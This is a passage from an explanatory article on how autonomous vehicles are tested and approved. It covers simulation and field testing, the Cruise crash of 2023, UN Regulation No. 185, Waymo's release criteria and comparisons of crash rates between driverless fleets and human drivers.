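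The same replacement test could help with the failures that MoDitector leaves unattributed. Wang and colleagues note that correcting one module might prevent some of these failures, even though several modules made errors. If perfect perception and a more cautious planner would each prevent a crash, developers can choose which module to repair. If neither change alone would prevent it, they have to change both modules or the contract between them.

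## What do tests of the whole system add?

Developers must find a crash before they can trace it to a module. System tests look for such failures by having the whole machine carry out a task, such as driving the shuttle from the station to the hospital. Testers judge the result by the system requirements, for example by checking whether the shuttle stopped in time, regardless of which module made it stop.

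### From the simulator to the public road

Moghadam and colleagues name simulation, hardware-in-the-loop testing and field testing as the common ways to test a complete driving system. The table has five steps because it splits field testing into three different activities.

| Step | What becomes real | Faults that can first appear |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The complete driving software, whose output moves a simulated vehicle | Small errors that build up over a drive; feedback between modules |
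| Hardware in the loop | The vehicle's own computer and electronics | Late output, lost messages, too little memory |
| Closed track | Sensors, brakes, tyres, road surface and weather | Weaker braking than the simulator assumed; glare, vibration and blind spots |
| Silent running on the road | Ordinary traffic, while a human drives | Objects and behaviour that nobody put in a test; false alarms |
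| Supervised driving | The vehicle's effect on other road users | Driving that confuses other people; trouble handing control to the supervisor |

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers send simulated sensor data to the computer that the shuttle will carry. Suppose the software needs 80 milliseconds per frame on an office workstation and 130 on the shuttle's computer. At ten frames a second, the shuttle's computer can't keep up and has to skip frames. Engineers would miss this problem if the simulator paused until the software finished each frame, as in the DriveFuzz tests.

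A later step can be more realistic in some ways and less in others. On a closed track, the shuttle's actions change the scene, but the pedestrians are dummies. Silent running, such as Tesla's shadow mode, involves real pedestrians but is an open-loop test, so the software's decisions don't affect the scene. If the software would have braked but the human drove on, the test can't show what braking would have caused.

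In supervised driving, the software controls the shuttle in real traffic. Other drivers can now react to it, perhaps by overtaking dangerously because it brakes too often. But the supervisor hides some faults, because each takeover ends the test just when the software's next action would have been most informative. Engineers then have to reconstruct what would probably have happened, usually in a simulator.

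### Scenarios and the search for failures

Test teams describe scenarios at three levels of detail. An abstract scenario is a sentence such as "A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van as the shuttle approaches." A parameterised scenario adds ranges, such as a walking speed of 0.5 to 3 m/s, a shuttle speed of 10 to 30 km/h and a distance of 5 to 40 metres between them. A concrete scenario fixes every value, for instance 1.4 m/s, 30 km/h and 18 metres, so a simulator can run it.

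A team learns little from most concrete scenarios. At 30 km/h the shuttle needs about 16 metres to stop. If the team draws the pedestrian's distance at random and the pedestrian stays in the path, braking can't prevent a collision in 31% of runs. In another 57%, the pedestrian is more than 20 metres away and the shuttle has room to spare. Only about 11% of runs fall in between, where a slightly late detection would determine whether the shuttle hits the pedestrian.

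Search tools concentrate on that band. Deeper, a tool by Moghadam and colleagues, looks for roads on which a lane-keeping system fails. It starts with a set of roads and measures how far the simulated car strays from the lane centre on each. It then combines and alters the roads that caused the largest deviations, and repeats the process.

In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2026) start from near misses instead. Their tool, Foresee, searches a simulation that ended safely for moments when another road user came close to the vehicle's path. It cuts out a short clip around each moment, slightly changes the other vehicle's model or steering, and reruns the clip. In an evaluation with 34,416 simulations, Foresee exposed 129% more failures than a version that chose the moments at random, and 38% more than an earlier failure predictor.

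More elaborate search doesn't always help. *Reinforcement learning for online testing of autonomous driving systems* (2024) repeated an experiment in which a learned search method had beaten random test generation, and found no advantage over random tests. A team should therefore run a random baseline before it trusts a search tool that finds no failures.

It is also hard to say when a team has tested enough scenarios. Code coverage can be measured against the number of lines in the program, but the team has to decide for itself how to count the possible scenarios. If it varies five quantities in ten steps each, there are 100,000 combinations, and running 10,000 of them gives 10% coverage. With 20 steps for each quantity, there are 3.2 million combinations, and the same tests cover about 0.3%. If the team keeps ten steps but adds rain as a sixth quantity, coverage is 1%.

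A coverage figure can still expose a gap, such as when the ODD includes wet roads but no test does. But it can't include quantities nobody thought to vary, and it gives a common situation the same weight as one that will never happen.

### Do tests on recorded data predict closed-loop driving?

A single run in a driving simulator can take several minutes, so testing on recorded data would save teams a lot of time if it produced the same results. In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) tested this with Autumn and Chauffeur, two networks that steer a car from camera images. They generated 50 random scenarios in a commercial simulator. In the open-loop test, the networks received images from a drive by the simulator's autopilot and passed if their steering differed from the autopilot's by less than 2.5 degrees on average. In the closed-loop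 test, each network steered the car itself and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

| Result | Autumn | Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 4 | 9 |
| Passed only on recorded images | 22 | 17 |
| Passed only in closed loop | 0 | 0 |
| Failed both tests | 24 | 24 |

The tests disagreed in 44% of scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur, and tests on recorded images always gave the more favourable result. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below one degree, but the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors that accumulate. A car whose heading is off by one degree drifts a metre sideways in 57 metres.

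*Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) challenged that explanation. It pointed out that an average over a whole drive can hide a short burst of large errors. If a network is wrong by 0.5 degrees for 57 seconds and by 10 degrees for the last three, its average error is about 1 degree, and it passes. The autopilot had also followed a different path from the networks, so its steering was a poor reference for the images the networks received just before a failure.

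They repeated the experiment with the same two network designs on a small radio-controlled car driving around an 11-metre track, and on a simulated copy. To cause failures, they corrupted the camera images with effects such as fog and blur. They measured the steering error only in the three seconds before the car left the road, using the most similar labelled image from the training data as the reference.

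| Network and car | Failures preceded by a large error | Normal driving with a small error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, simulated | 16 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 94% |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 100% |
| Autumn, physical | 16 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 83% |
| Chauffeur, physical | 16 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 81% |

The counts here come from the paper's table, but its text gives 86% for the last row. When Stocco and colleagues instead averaged the error over whole simulated drives, as in the original study, it was small in 11 of Autumn's 18 failures and 9 of Chauffeur's.

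The replication shows that averaging caused much of the disagreement. It doesn't show that recorded data can replace closed-loop tests, because the researchers needed a closed-loop failure to know which three seconds to examine. The failures they examined also came from corrupted images, which can cause large errors immediately, whereas a slow drift might not. On the physical car, the networks sometimes drove safely despite large errors, partly because they took bends differently from the human driver. A large error on recorded data is therefore a reason to investigate a network, but not always a reason to reject it.

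Later work has mostly supported the original warning. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared open-loop errors with closed-loop driving scores for 82 models in the CARLA simulator. Two error measures designed to predict driving success had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score, where 1 would be perfect. Giving more weight to errors on images where the model was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69. All 82 models were variants of one design, some deliberately weakened, so the figures may not carry over to other designs. On a small real car driving longer routes, an ordinary measure of steering and speed error predicted the driving score better than the new measure did.

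In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, NAVSIM's overall score correlated much better with closed-loop driving, but the correlation was only 0.45 for its collision score, compared with 0.83 for its progress score. A team interested mainly in safety therefore has less reason to trust NAVSIM than the overall correlation suggests.

The difference is clearest in turns at junctions. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 269 turns from three simulators and tested six published end-to-end models. On NAVSIM's recorded frames, the four models with a NAVSIM score passed 86% to 95% of turns. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the same four passed 9% to 68%, depending on the model and the simulator. A replay of the human driver's path passed 88% to 100%.

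Gao and colleagues also found direct evidence of the feedback that Ul Haq and colleagues had proposed. Inside junctions, one model's plan went outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2% to 3% of frames when they placed the model at positions from the human's drive, and in 12% when the model drove itself.

To find out which errors mattered, they reran turns that a model had passed, but moved the car slightly at the entrance to the junction. Rotating the car by 4 degrees towards the model's weaker side made three models fail between a fifth and a third of these turns, while shifting it sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. They then reran turns that models had failed and corrected the planned heading, typically by less than two degrees at a time. The models passed about half of these turns. The human driver's heading was rarely off in this way, so recorded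 frames contain few examples.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends supporting any claim about a driving model with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other traffic reacts.

### How far can a team trust the simulator?

The same turns show how much a closed-loop result depends on the simulator. One model, WA-JEPA, passed 68% of turns in HUGSIM, 33% in Odyssey and 9% in AlpaSim. The simulators contain different roads, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the simulator software. But when Gao and colleagues changed only the controller that follows the planned path in Odyssey, their own model passed half as many turns. Models also did best in the simulator their developers had used, passing an average of 64% of turns there and 36% in the other two. A team that develops and tests its vehicle in one simulator can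 end up with software that suits that simulator.

Overall scores can hide such weaknesses too. WA-JEPA and another model, garage, both scored 0.46 in HUGSIM, but WA-JEPA passed 68% of the turns and garage passed 51%. Reporting results for each manoeuvre, as Gao and colleagues recommend, would show the difference.

One precaution is to run the same test in several simulators, as *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes. A failure that appears in all of them is less likely to be an artefact of one simulator. A pass in all of them is weaker evidence, because they may all leave out the same thing. Aich and colleagues note, for example, that CARLA doesn't yet simulate potholes or brick roads.

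#### Simulated and real sensors

A network can respond differently to simulated images than to real ones, even if a person considers the simulated images realistic. Before their main experiment, Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated sequences with real ones that required similar steering. The difference in average error between the real and simulated versions was less than 2.5 degrees in 97% of pairs for Autumn, but in only 68% for Chauffeur. In all the other pairs, Chauffeur did worse on the simulated images. A simulator would therefore raise false alarms about Chauffeur, and a team might waste time repairing faults that don't exist on the road.

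*Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared virtual and physical tests of small self-driving cars. Stocco and colleagues cite its estimate that 60% of results transferred between the two. In their own experiment, they used a generative network to translate between real and simulated images, which made the steering errors on the two much more similar. The method needs real images of similar scenes, so it can't show how a sensor would respond to weather that nobody has recorded.

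#### Learned simulators

In a newer approach, HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey reconstruct scenes from real drives and render what the camera would show from wherever the tested vehicle goes. This makes the scenes in a closed-loop test look much like a real street without an artist having to build them.

The other road users may still follow the recording. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts Openpilot to these simulators, describes a car that stops correctly but sets off later than the human did. The vehicle behind repeats its recorded movement and drives into it. A real driver would probably have waited, so the collision reveals little about the software. Replayed traffic can also hide real problems, because it never responds badly to hesitant driving.

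Generative world models predict the next camera images from the vehicle's actions. They could create scenes that no one has recorded, but they might also make a pedestrian disappear between frames. Without an independent record of what the scene contains, testers couldn't tell whether the detector missed the pedestrian or the simulator removed them.

#### Runs that don't repeat, and other practical obstacles

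*A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (Afzal, Katz and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 82 robot developers in late 2019. About 85% had used simulation for testing, but 28 of the 82 had decided against using it for at least one project. Fifteen of those 28 cited a lack of realism, and fifteen cited a lack of time or resources. One developer's model had no tyres, so it behaved unrealistically when the robot cornered or accelerated at higher speeds.

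Developers also complained that identical starting conditions gave different results. This makes it hard to confirm a repair, because a failure may disappear by chance. Other obstacles included poor documentation, the labor of building test environments, and slow simulation of several high-resolution cameras. Some simulators needed a display or couldn't be run from a script, which made them awkward for automatic testing after every software change. The survey recruited volunteers online, so the percentages may not represent the whole industry.

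Simulation has since become standard for testing driving software, according to Naziri and Stocco, but repeatability remains a problem. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) partly solves it with a tool that records the messages between modules during a system test and uses them to rebuild the planner's inputs. The resulting planner tests reproduced all 658 collision failures from the system tests, gave the same result every time and cut the time to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%. A team still needs the system test to find the failure, and must rerun it after a repair to check how the new plan changes the rest of the drive.

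### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. Cruise commissioned investigations from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their published findings into a timeline. Exponent's technical analysis is heavily redacted (Stanford CIS, 2024), so some details remain unknown.

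The taxi and a human-driven Nissan had set off side by side from a traffic light. The pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against her signal.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The taxi predicts that the pedestrian will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, which the software doesn't consider |
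| −4.7 | The pedestrian stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −2.0 | The taxi stops tracking her, then recognises her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane about 6.6 metres ahead; braking now would have avoided contact |
| −0.25 | The taxi sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h and classifies the collision as a side impact |
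| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | It detects wheel slip, caused by her legs, and begins to slow |
| 8.8 | It stops again, after dragging her about 6 metres |

The manoeuvre was meant to make the situation safer. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), published by the US vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, Cruise's collision detection software decided whether the car should pull out of traffic or stay where it was. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact, when a stationary car could cause another crash. But the software had misidentified the type of collision and no longer had a record of the pedestrian. Her lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software did not classify or track them after the impact.

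Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, but the recall covered 950 units of the driving system. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The state said it did so partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash.

A test of an ordinary scenario could have exposed one of the earlier weaknesses. While the pedestrian was in the taxi's lane, the taxi sped up from 9 to 22 km/h because it predicted that she would leave the lane in time. She did leave in time, so a test that counts only collisions would have passed the taxi. Koopman notes that California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or take other action to protect the pedestrian. A test that checked for compliance with this rule would probably have flagged the acceleration.

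The dragging is easier to anticipate if a team considers an abstract scenario, not only the exact sequence of events. Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", but the abstract scenario doesn't depend on the Nissan or the crosswalk. It requires only that the vehicle has stopped after a collision and a person is underneath it. Its parameters would include where the person lies, which sensors can detect any part of the body, and whether the tracker lost the person before the impact. The vehicle must stay still until somebody has checked.

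Testers could run this scenario on a closed track with a dummy under a stationary car. They would send the post-collision software a report of a side impact, delete the pedestrian from the tracker's list, and see whether the car moved. This would test the dangerous decision without reproducing the collision that led to it. A second series of tests, with a moving car and a dummy thrown into its path, could then show how often the software misjudges an impact.

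The test environment affects whether this fault can be found. A simulator that ends each run at the first contact would have recorded the collision but not the dragging. A simulator that kept running would still have to reproduce the lidar's blind areas close to the car and the resistance of a body against the wheels. Supervised driving probably wouldn't have revealed the fault, because an attentive supervisor would have taken control after the impact.

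A full rehearsal should also include the remote staff. The taxi waited only a twentieth of a second after stopping before it began to pull over, so it was already moving when the staff connected, within five seconds of the impact. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests requiring remote confirmation before a vehicle moves again after hitting a pedestrian. For that rule to work, the vehicle must also wait when it has hit something and can't account for a pedestrian who was nearby moments earlier.

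## What should count as passing the acceptance test?

An acceptance criterion is a condition a finished machine must meet before its maker may release it. Cruise had decided that its taxi was fit to drive without a supervisor, and Exponent identified no hardware or software failure after the crash. If the taxi worked as designed, part of the fault lay in Cruise's acceptance criteria.

A criterion must be turned into a validation target, a test result with a clear pass mark, before anyone can test it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how to do this under ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise in road vehicles when nothing has malfunctioned. A manufacturer chooses a benchmark, derives an acceptable level of risk from it, and then sets the target. For the shuttle bus, the benchmark might be the town's bus drivers, the criterion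 at most one serious injury per 10 million kilometres, and the validation target 30 million simulated kilometres without a serious injury. If the simulated traffic is too easy, the shuttle can reach the target and still fail to meet the criterion.

### Four standards

Fixed tests are the easiest standard to explain. Testers might run the shuttle through 200 scenarios and release it only if it passes all of them. According to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), road authorities want unambiguous results they can explain to politicians and the public, and a list of passed tests suits them well. But the results cover only those 200 scenarios. Someone has to choose them, and a developer who knows them in advance can train the software to pass.

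*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) adds a second stage for this reason. A vehicle that breaks a fixed rule fails immediately. If it breaks none, assessors estimate its risk and compare it with a tolerable level. One way to estimate the risk is to add up every scenario in the ODD:

risk = sum of (frequency of the scenario × chance of a crash × severity of the crash)

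Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 1,000 kilometres, and the shuttle hits one in 100,000 of these pedestrians. That scenario adds one collision per 100 million kilometres. The assessors still need to know how many collisions are tolerable.

The crash record of human drivers can supply that figure. The principle of positive risk balance requires a new vehicle to reduce overall risk compared with today's traffic. A French rule, GAMAB, requires it to be at least as good overall as a comparable existing system. Most people want to know whether the vehicle will reduce injuries, and both rules address that. They also favour early release. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, the company's page of crash data, cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled different release dates and found that releasing vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than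 waiting years for much safer ones. However, neither rule specifies which drivers, roads and crashes to count, and a manufacturer can only predict a crash rate before release.

The average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted ones, so some regulators use a stricter comparison. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examines UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, and the European Union's rules for driverless vehicles. Both sets of rules call a risk unreasonable if it is "increased compared to a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

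Nobody can calculate the crash rate of competent and careful drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Testers therefore have to compare the vehicle with a model of such a driver, one scenario at a time. Waymo's modelled driver is sober and watching the potential collision. Someone still has to decide how quickly that driver reacts, and whether they slow down beside a parked van in case a pedestrian steps out.

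The broadest standard is the absence of unreasonable risk, which can cover hacking, worn sensors and poor maintenance as well as driving. Nolte and colleagues found that the UN and EU rules define "unreasonable" but not "risk" or "safety". Engineers who call a vehicle safe usually mean that its remaining risk is low enough, but the public may think they mean that nobody will get hurt. Nolte and colleagues also argue that "harm" could include lost mobility or broken laws, as well as injuries.

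### Two hard cases

The choice of standard matters most for vehicles that do well on some measures and badly on others. Suppose a shuttle often brakes hard for shadows, which breaks no traffic law but sometimes causes the cars behind to run into it. Or suppose human drivers have 400 crashes per 100 million miles, of which 10 involve cyclists, while a driverless fleet has 120, of which 20 involve cyclists. The fleet has 70% fewer crashes overall but twice as many that involve cyclists.

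| Standard | Shuttle that brakes for shadows | Fleet that hits more cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Passes unless a test penalises needless braking | Passes unless the tests include the situations in which it hits cyclists |
| Fewer crashes than human drivers | Resulting collisions count against it, but delays don't | Passes |
| Competent and careful driver | Fails if testers run the model driver through the same scenes | Fails if testers compare cyclist scenarios separately |
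| Absence of unreasonable risk | Depends on whether harm includes disrupted traffic | Depends on whether cyclists have their own limit |

The UN and EU definition is a problem in the second case because it refers to the "overall level of risk" for occupants and other road users. Read literally, it lets a large reduction in risk for passengers make up for a higher risk to cyclists. A separate limit for each group would prevent this, but the team would then need enough evidence about each group.

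### UN Regulation No. 185

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026). The rules consist of Regulation No. 185, for countries where an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale, and a matching global technical regulation, which can also serve countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers.

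The rules combine two of the four standards. A manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The manufacturer's main duties are:

- **Safety management.** The company needs procedures for finding and handling hazards throughout the system's life, and auditors check them.
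- **Credible test environments.** The company must show that its simulations, track tests and road tests deserve trust, for example by comparing simulated and real stopping distances.
- **A safety case.** The company must argue in writing that the system is safe enough for its stated use, and must back the argument with evidence.
- **In-service monitoring.** After release, the company must keep checking how the vehicles perform and report serious events to the authorities.

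A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones that a reviewer can check. After the Cruise crash, a shuttle company might claim that its vehicle never drives off with a person underneath. The company could argue that the shuttle detects every contact, that any contact blocks the motor, and that only a remote operator who has checked the cameras can release it. The evidence might include track tests with a dummy under the vehicle. A reviewer could then ask whether the contact sensors register a slow, soft impact. If they don't, the argument fails, even if the rest of the evidence is good.

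Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month.

#### The case for and against fewer thresholds

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

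This approach makes sense because a pass mark that suits a shuttle at 30 km/h would be wrong for a lorry on a motorway. Developers could also train learned software to pass any published list of tests, and traffic contains more situations than a regulator can list in advance. A safety case can deal with the hazards of a particular vehicle and route, and monitoring can reveal hazards that everybody missed. There is also little agreement on what to measure. Engineers at Waymo argue that industry and regulators must agree on which measures to combine before they can set minimum values.

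The main objection is that the outcome depends heavily on who judges the case. The company that wants approval writes the argument and selects the evidence, and an authority with few specialists may struggle to find the weak point. Countries that apply Regulation No. 185 also recognise one another's approvals, so a lenient decision in one can put vehicles on the roads in another. When Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also apply to authorities that accept an approval, the British representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it.

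The guidance that should make decisions more uniform will also come late. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum won't vote on it until March 2027, when the regulation may already be in force. UNECE's *ADS IWG* lists subjects that the first versions leave out, including remote assistance and a common vocabulary for describing an ODD. Omitting remote assistance leaves a serious gap, as the Cruise crash showed.

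Even basic terms are still undecided. The definition of "other road users" doesn't include animals, and UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records a proposal to add them. Some experts asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

A better arrangement would keep the safety case and add a short list of fixed tests as a minimum, as in the two-stage proposal of 2020. A vehicle that drives off with a dummy underneath should fail, whatever its safety case contains. Individual countries may move in this direction, since China told the drafting group that its national regulation builds on the global text and adds more detailed provisions.

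### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo has published the most detailed account of how a company decides whether its driving system passes. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each new version of the system.

| Criterion | What Waymo looks for before release |
|---|---|
| System safety | Engineers have analysed hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and reduced those above a risk target |
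| Cybersecurity | They have dealt with weaknesses that attackers could plausibly exploit |
| Verification and validation | Each requirement has passed its tests, or the remaining risk is known and tracked |
| Collision avoidance | In conflicts that others start, the system scores well enough against the model of an attentive driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Predicted crashes per million miles, at each level of severity, compare well with a human benchmark |
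| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving stay within target rates |
| Rules of the road | The system reaches minimum scores in scenarios and target rates in driving |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists meets separate targets |
| High severity | The system copes with foreseeable situations that could cause severe injuries |
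| Conservative severity estimates | Engineers have judged each reported bug by its worst plausible outcome and dealt with it |
| Risk management | Senior staff have reviewed every known risk above "very low" |
| Field safety | Staff monitor the fleet and can suspend all or part of the service |

Two of these criteria address the hard cases. A shuttle that brakes for shadows would probably struggle to meet the criterion on impeded progress, and a fleet that hits more cyclists would struggle to meet the one on vulnerable road users. Several others concern the quality of the company's work rather than how the vehicle drives.

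Waymo's release decision passes through three levels. The specialists responsible for each method propose its targets and report its results. A committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation based on these reports, and a safety board approves both the targets and the release. Waymo fixes the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result. The board can also approve a version with restrictions. For example, it can exclude driving in dense fog, cap the fleet's total mileage, allow more of that mileage in one city than in another, or limit the new software to a few cars at first.

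Favarò and colleagues write that none of the twelve criteria outranks the others and that a single failing measure seldom leads to a finding of unreasonable risk, although single events have blocked releases in the past. This is reasonable because some measures are less reliable than others, but it also means that a good result on one criterion can make up for a poor one on another. Waymo's paper also gives no numerical targets, so an outsider can't tell what result would have led the board to refuse a release.

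All three levels are inside the company. A separate team writes the safety case and another internal reviewer checks it, which reduces bias but doesn't replace an outside assessor. The high-severity criterion also depends on what staff consider foreseeable. Cruise's staff had dismissed the kind of impact in its crash as unrealistic, so a similar criterion might not have helped there. Among other developers, Aurora has published the structure of its safety case, and Gatik has published a plan for assessing its own.

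Aviation regulators do publish a number for large passenger aircraft. A system failure that would cause a catastrophe must be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. For software, regulators prescribe how rigorously a company must develop it, on the scale from A to E, and don't try to measure it against that figure. Makers of industrial robots have commonly had to keep dangerous failures of a safety function below one per million hours. Like ISO 26262, that limit concerns malfunctions, so it doesn't cover a working detector that overlooks a person.

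### How much driving would be enough?

Koopman and Wagner showed in 2016 what a limit like the one for aircraft would mean for cars. Suppose a million vehicles each drive for one hour a day, and the public will accept one catastrophic failure of their computers every 1,000 days:

1,000,000 vehicles × 1 hour a day × 1,000 days = 1 billion hours

The computers can therefore be allowed at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the 3/*n* formula for clean trials, a company would need three billion hours of testing without such a failure to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred test cars driving day and night would take about 3,400 years to log those hours.

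Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND started from human drivers instead. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), they used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The same formula gives

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would need about 12.5 years. If one person died along the way, the total would rise to about 435 million miles.

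The 275 million miles are the distance over which human drivers would cause three deaths. A fleet with no crashes of a given kind can show that it beats human drivers once it has driven far enough that they would have had about three. For more common crashes, that takes far fewer miles. The first three rows below use Waymo's human benchmarks for the cities it serves.

| Outcome | Rate for human drivers | Miles needed without one |
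|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 per million miles | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
| Death, national rate | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million |

In 2016, no driverless fleet came close to the last row. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, though they ran many versions of the software. At an assumed average of 25 miles per hour, that is about 11 million hours, or roughly 1% of the billion hours in Koopman and Wagner's example.

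### Crash records of driverless fleets

The most useful independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. It compares Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. Waymo's own figures run to June 2026.

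| Source and mileage | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million | Crash worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% (−60% to −75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million | Crash with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% (−68% to −89%) |
| Waymo, 271.3 million | Crash with an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% (−79% to −85%) |
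| Waymo, 271.3 million | Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% (−77% to −85%) |
| Waymo, 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% (−85% to −99%) |

The intervals for Waymo's figures are calculated from the number of crashes, with the human rate taken as exact. The last row is based on only about three crashes, but human drivers would have had 58, and chance alone can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

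Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there. The overall human rate is weighted towards Phoenix and Los Angeles, where most of the human driving took place. If it is weighted by Waymo's mileage instead, about 192 crashes would be expected, and Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer. The mix of cities therefore hardly affects the overall result.

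The records are also relevant to driving that is lawful but unexpected. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's rate of hitting the car ahead was 91% lower than the human rate. Its rate of being hit from behind was only 40% lower, with an interval from 65% lower to 3% higher. In later data, rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's crashes with injuries. This could be because the drivers behind are inattentive or because Waymo's cars brake in ways that surprise them.

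Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked for signs of the second explanation in 828 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles were stationary 52% of the time and human-driven vehicles 65%, so Jang found no sign that unusual stopping was causing the crashes. This is weak evidence about abrupt braking, because a car that brakes suddenly may still be moving when it is hit. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, automated vehicles were stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles, but they may have been either waiting properly or blocking traffic.

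### Disputes over the human benchmark

The first difficulty is deciding which crashes to count. Until June 2025, American rules required companies to report almost any contact, while human drivers often don't report minor crashes. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 372 driverless Waymo incidents and kept the 64 in which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police.

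Without this filter, all 372 incidents would count and Waymo's rate would be 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate of 4.06, though that would compare minor Waymo incidents with serious human crashes. The two rates would be equal if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 of the 308 incidents they left out. Across all companies, the police were involved in 16% of the excluded incidents. Adding back that share of Waymo's excluded incidents would raise its total to about 113 crashes, and its rate would still be 44% below the human rate.

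Location matters even more. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo adjusts its figure upward because about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, but that raises the rate by less than half. Much of the remaining difference is probably because Waymo uses county data and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland.

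| Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's count, 0.67 | Waymo's benchmark, 6.71 | −90% |
| Waymo's count, 0.67 | Institute's benchmark, 1.27 | −47% |
| Institute's count, 0.31 | Institute's benchmark, 1.27 | −76% |

The middle row understates Waymo's advantage because it compares a broad count of Waymo's crashes with a narrow count of everyone else's. Waymo still does better in all three rows, so the dispute is more about how large the improvement is than whether there is one.

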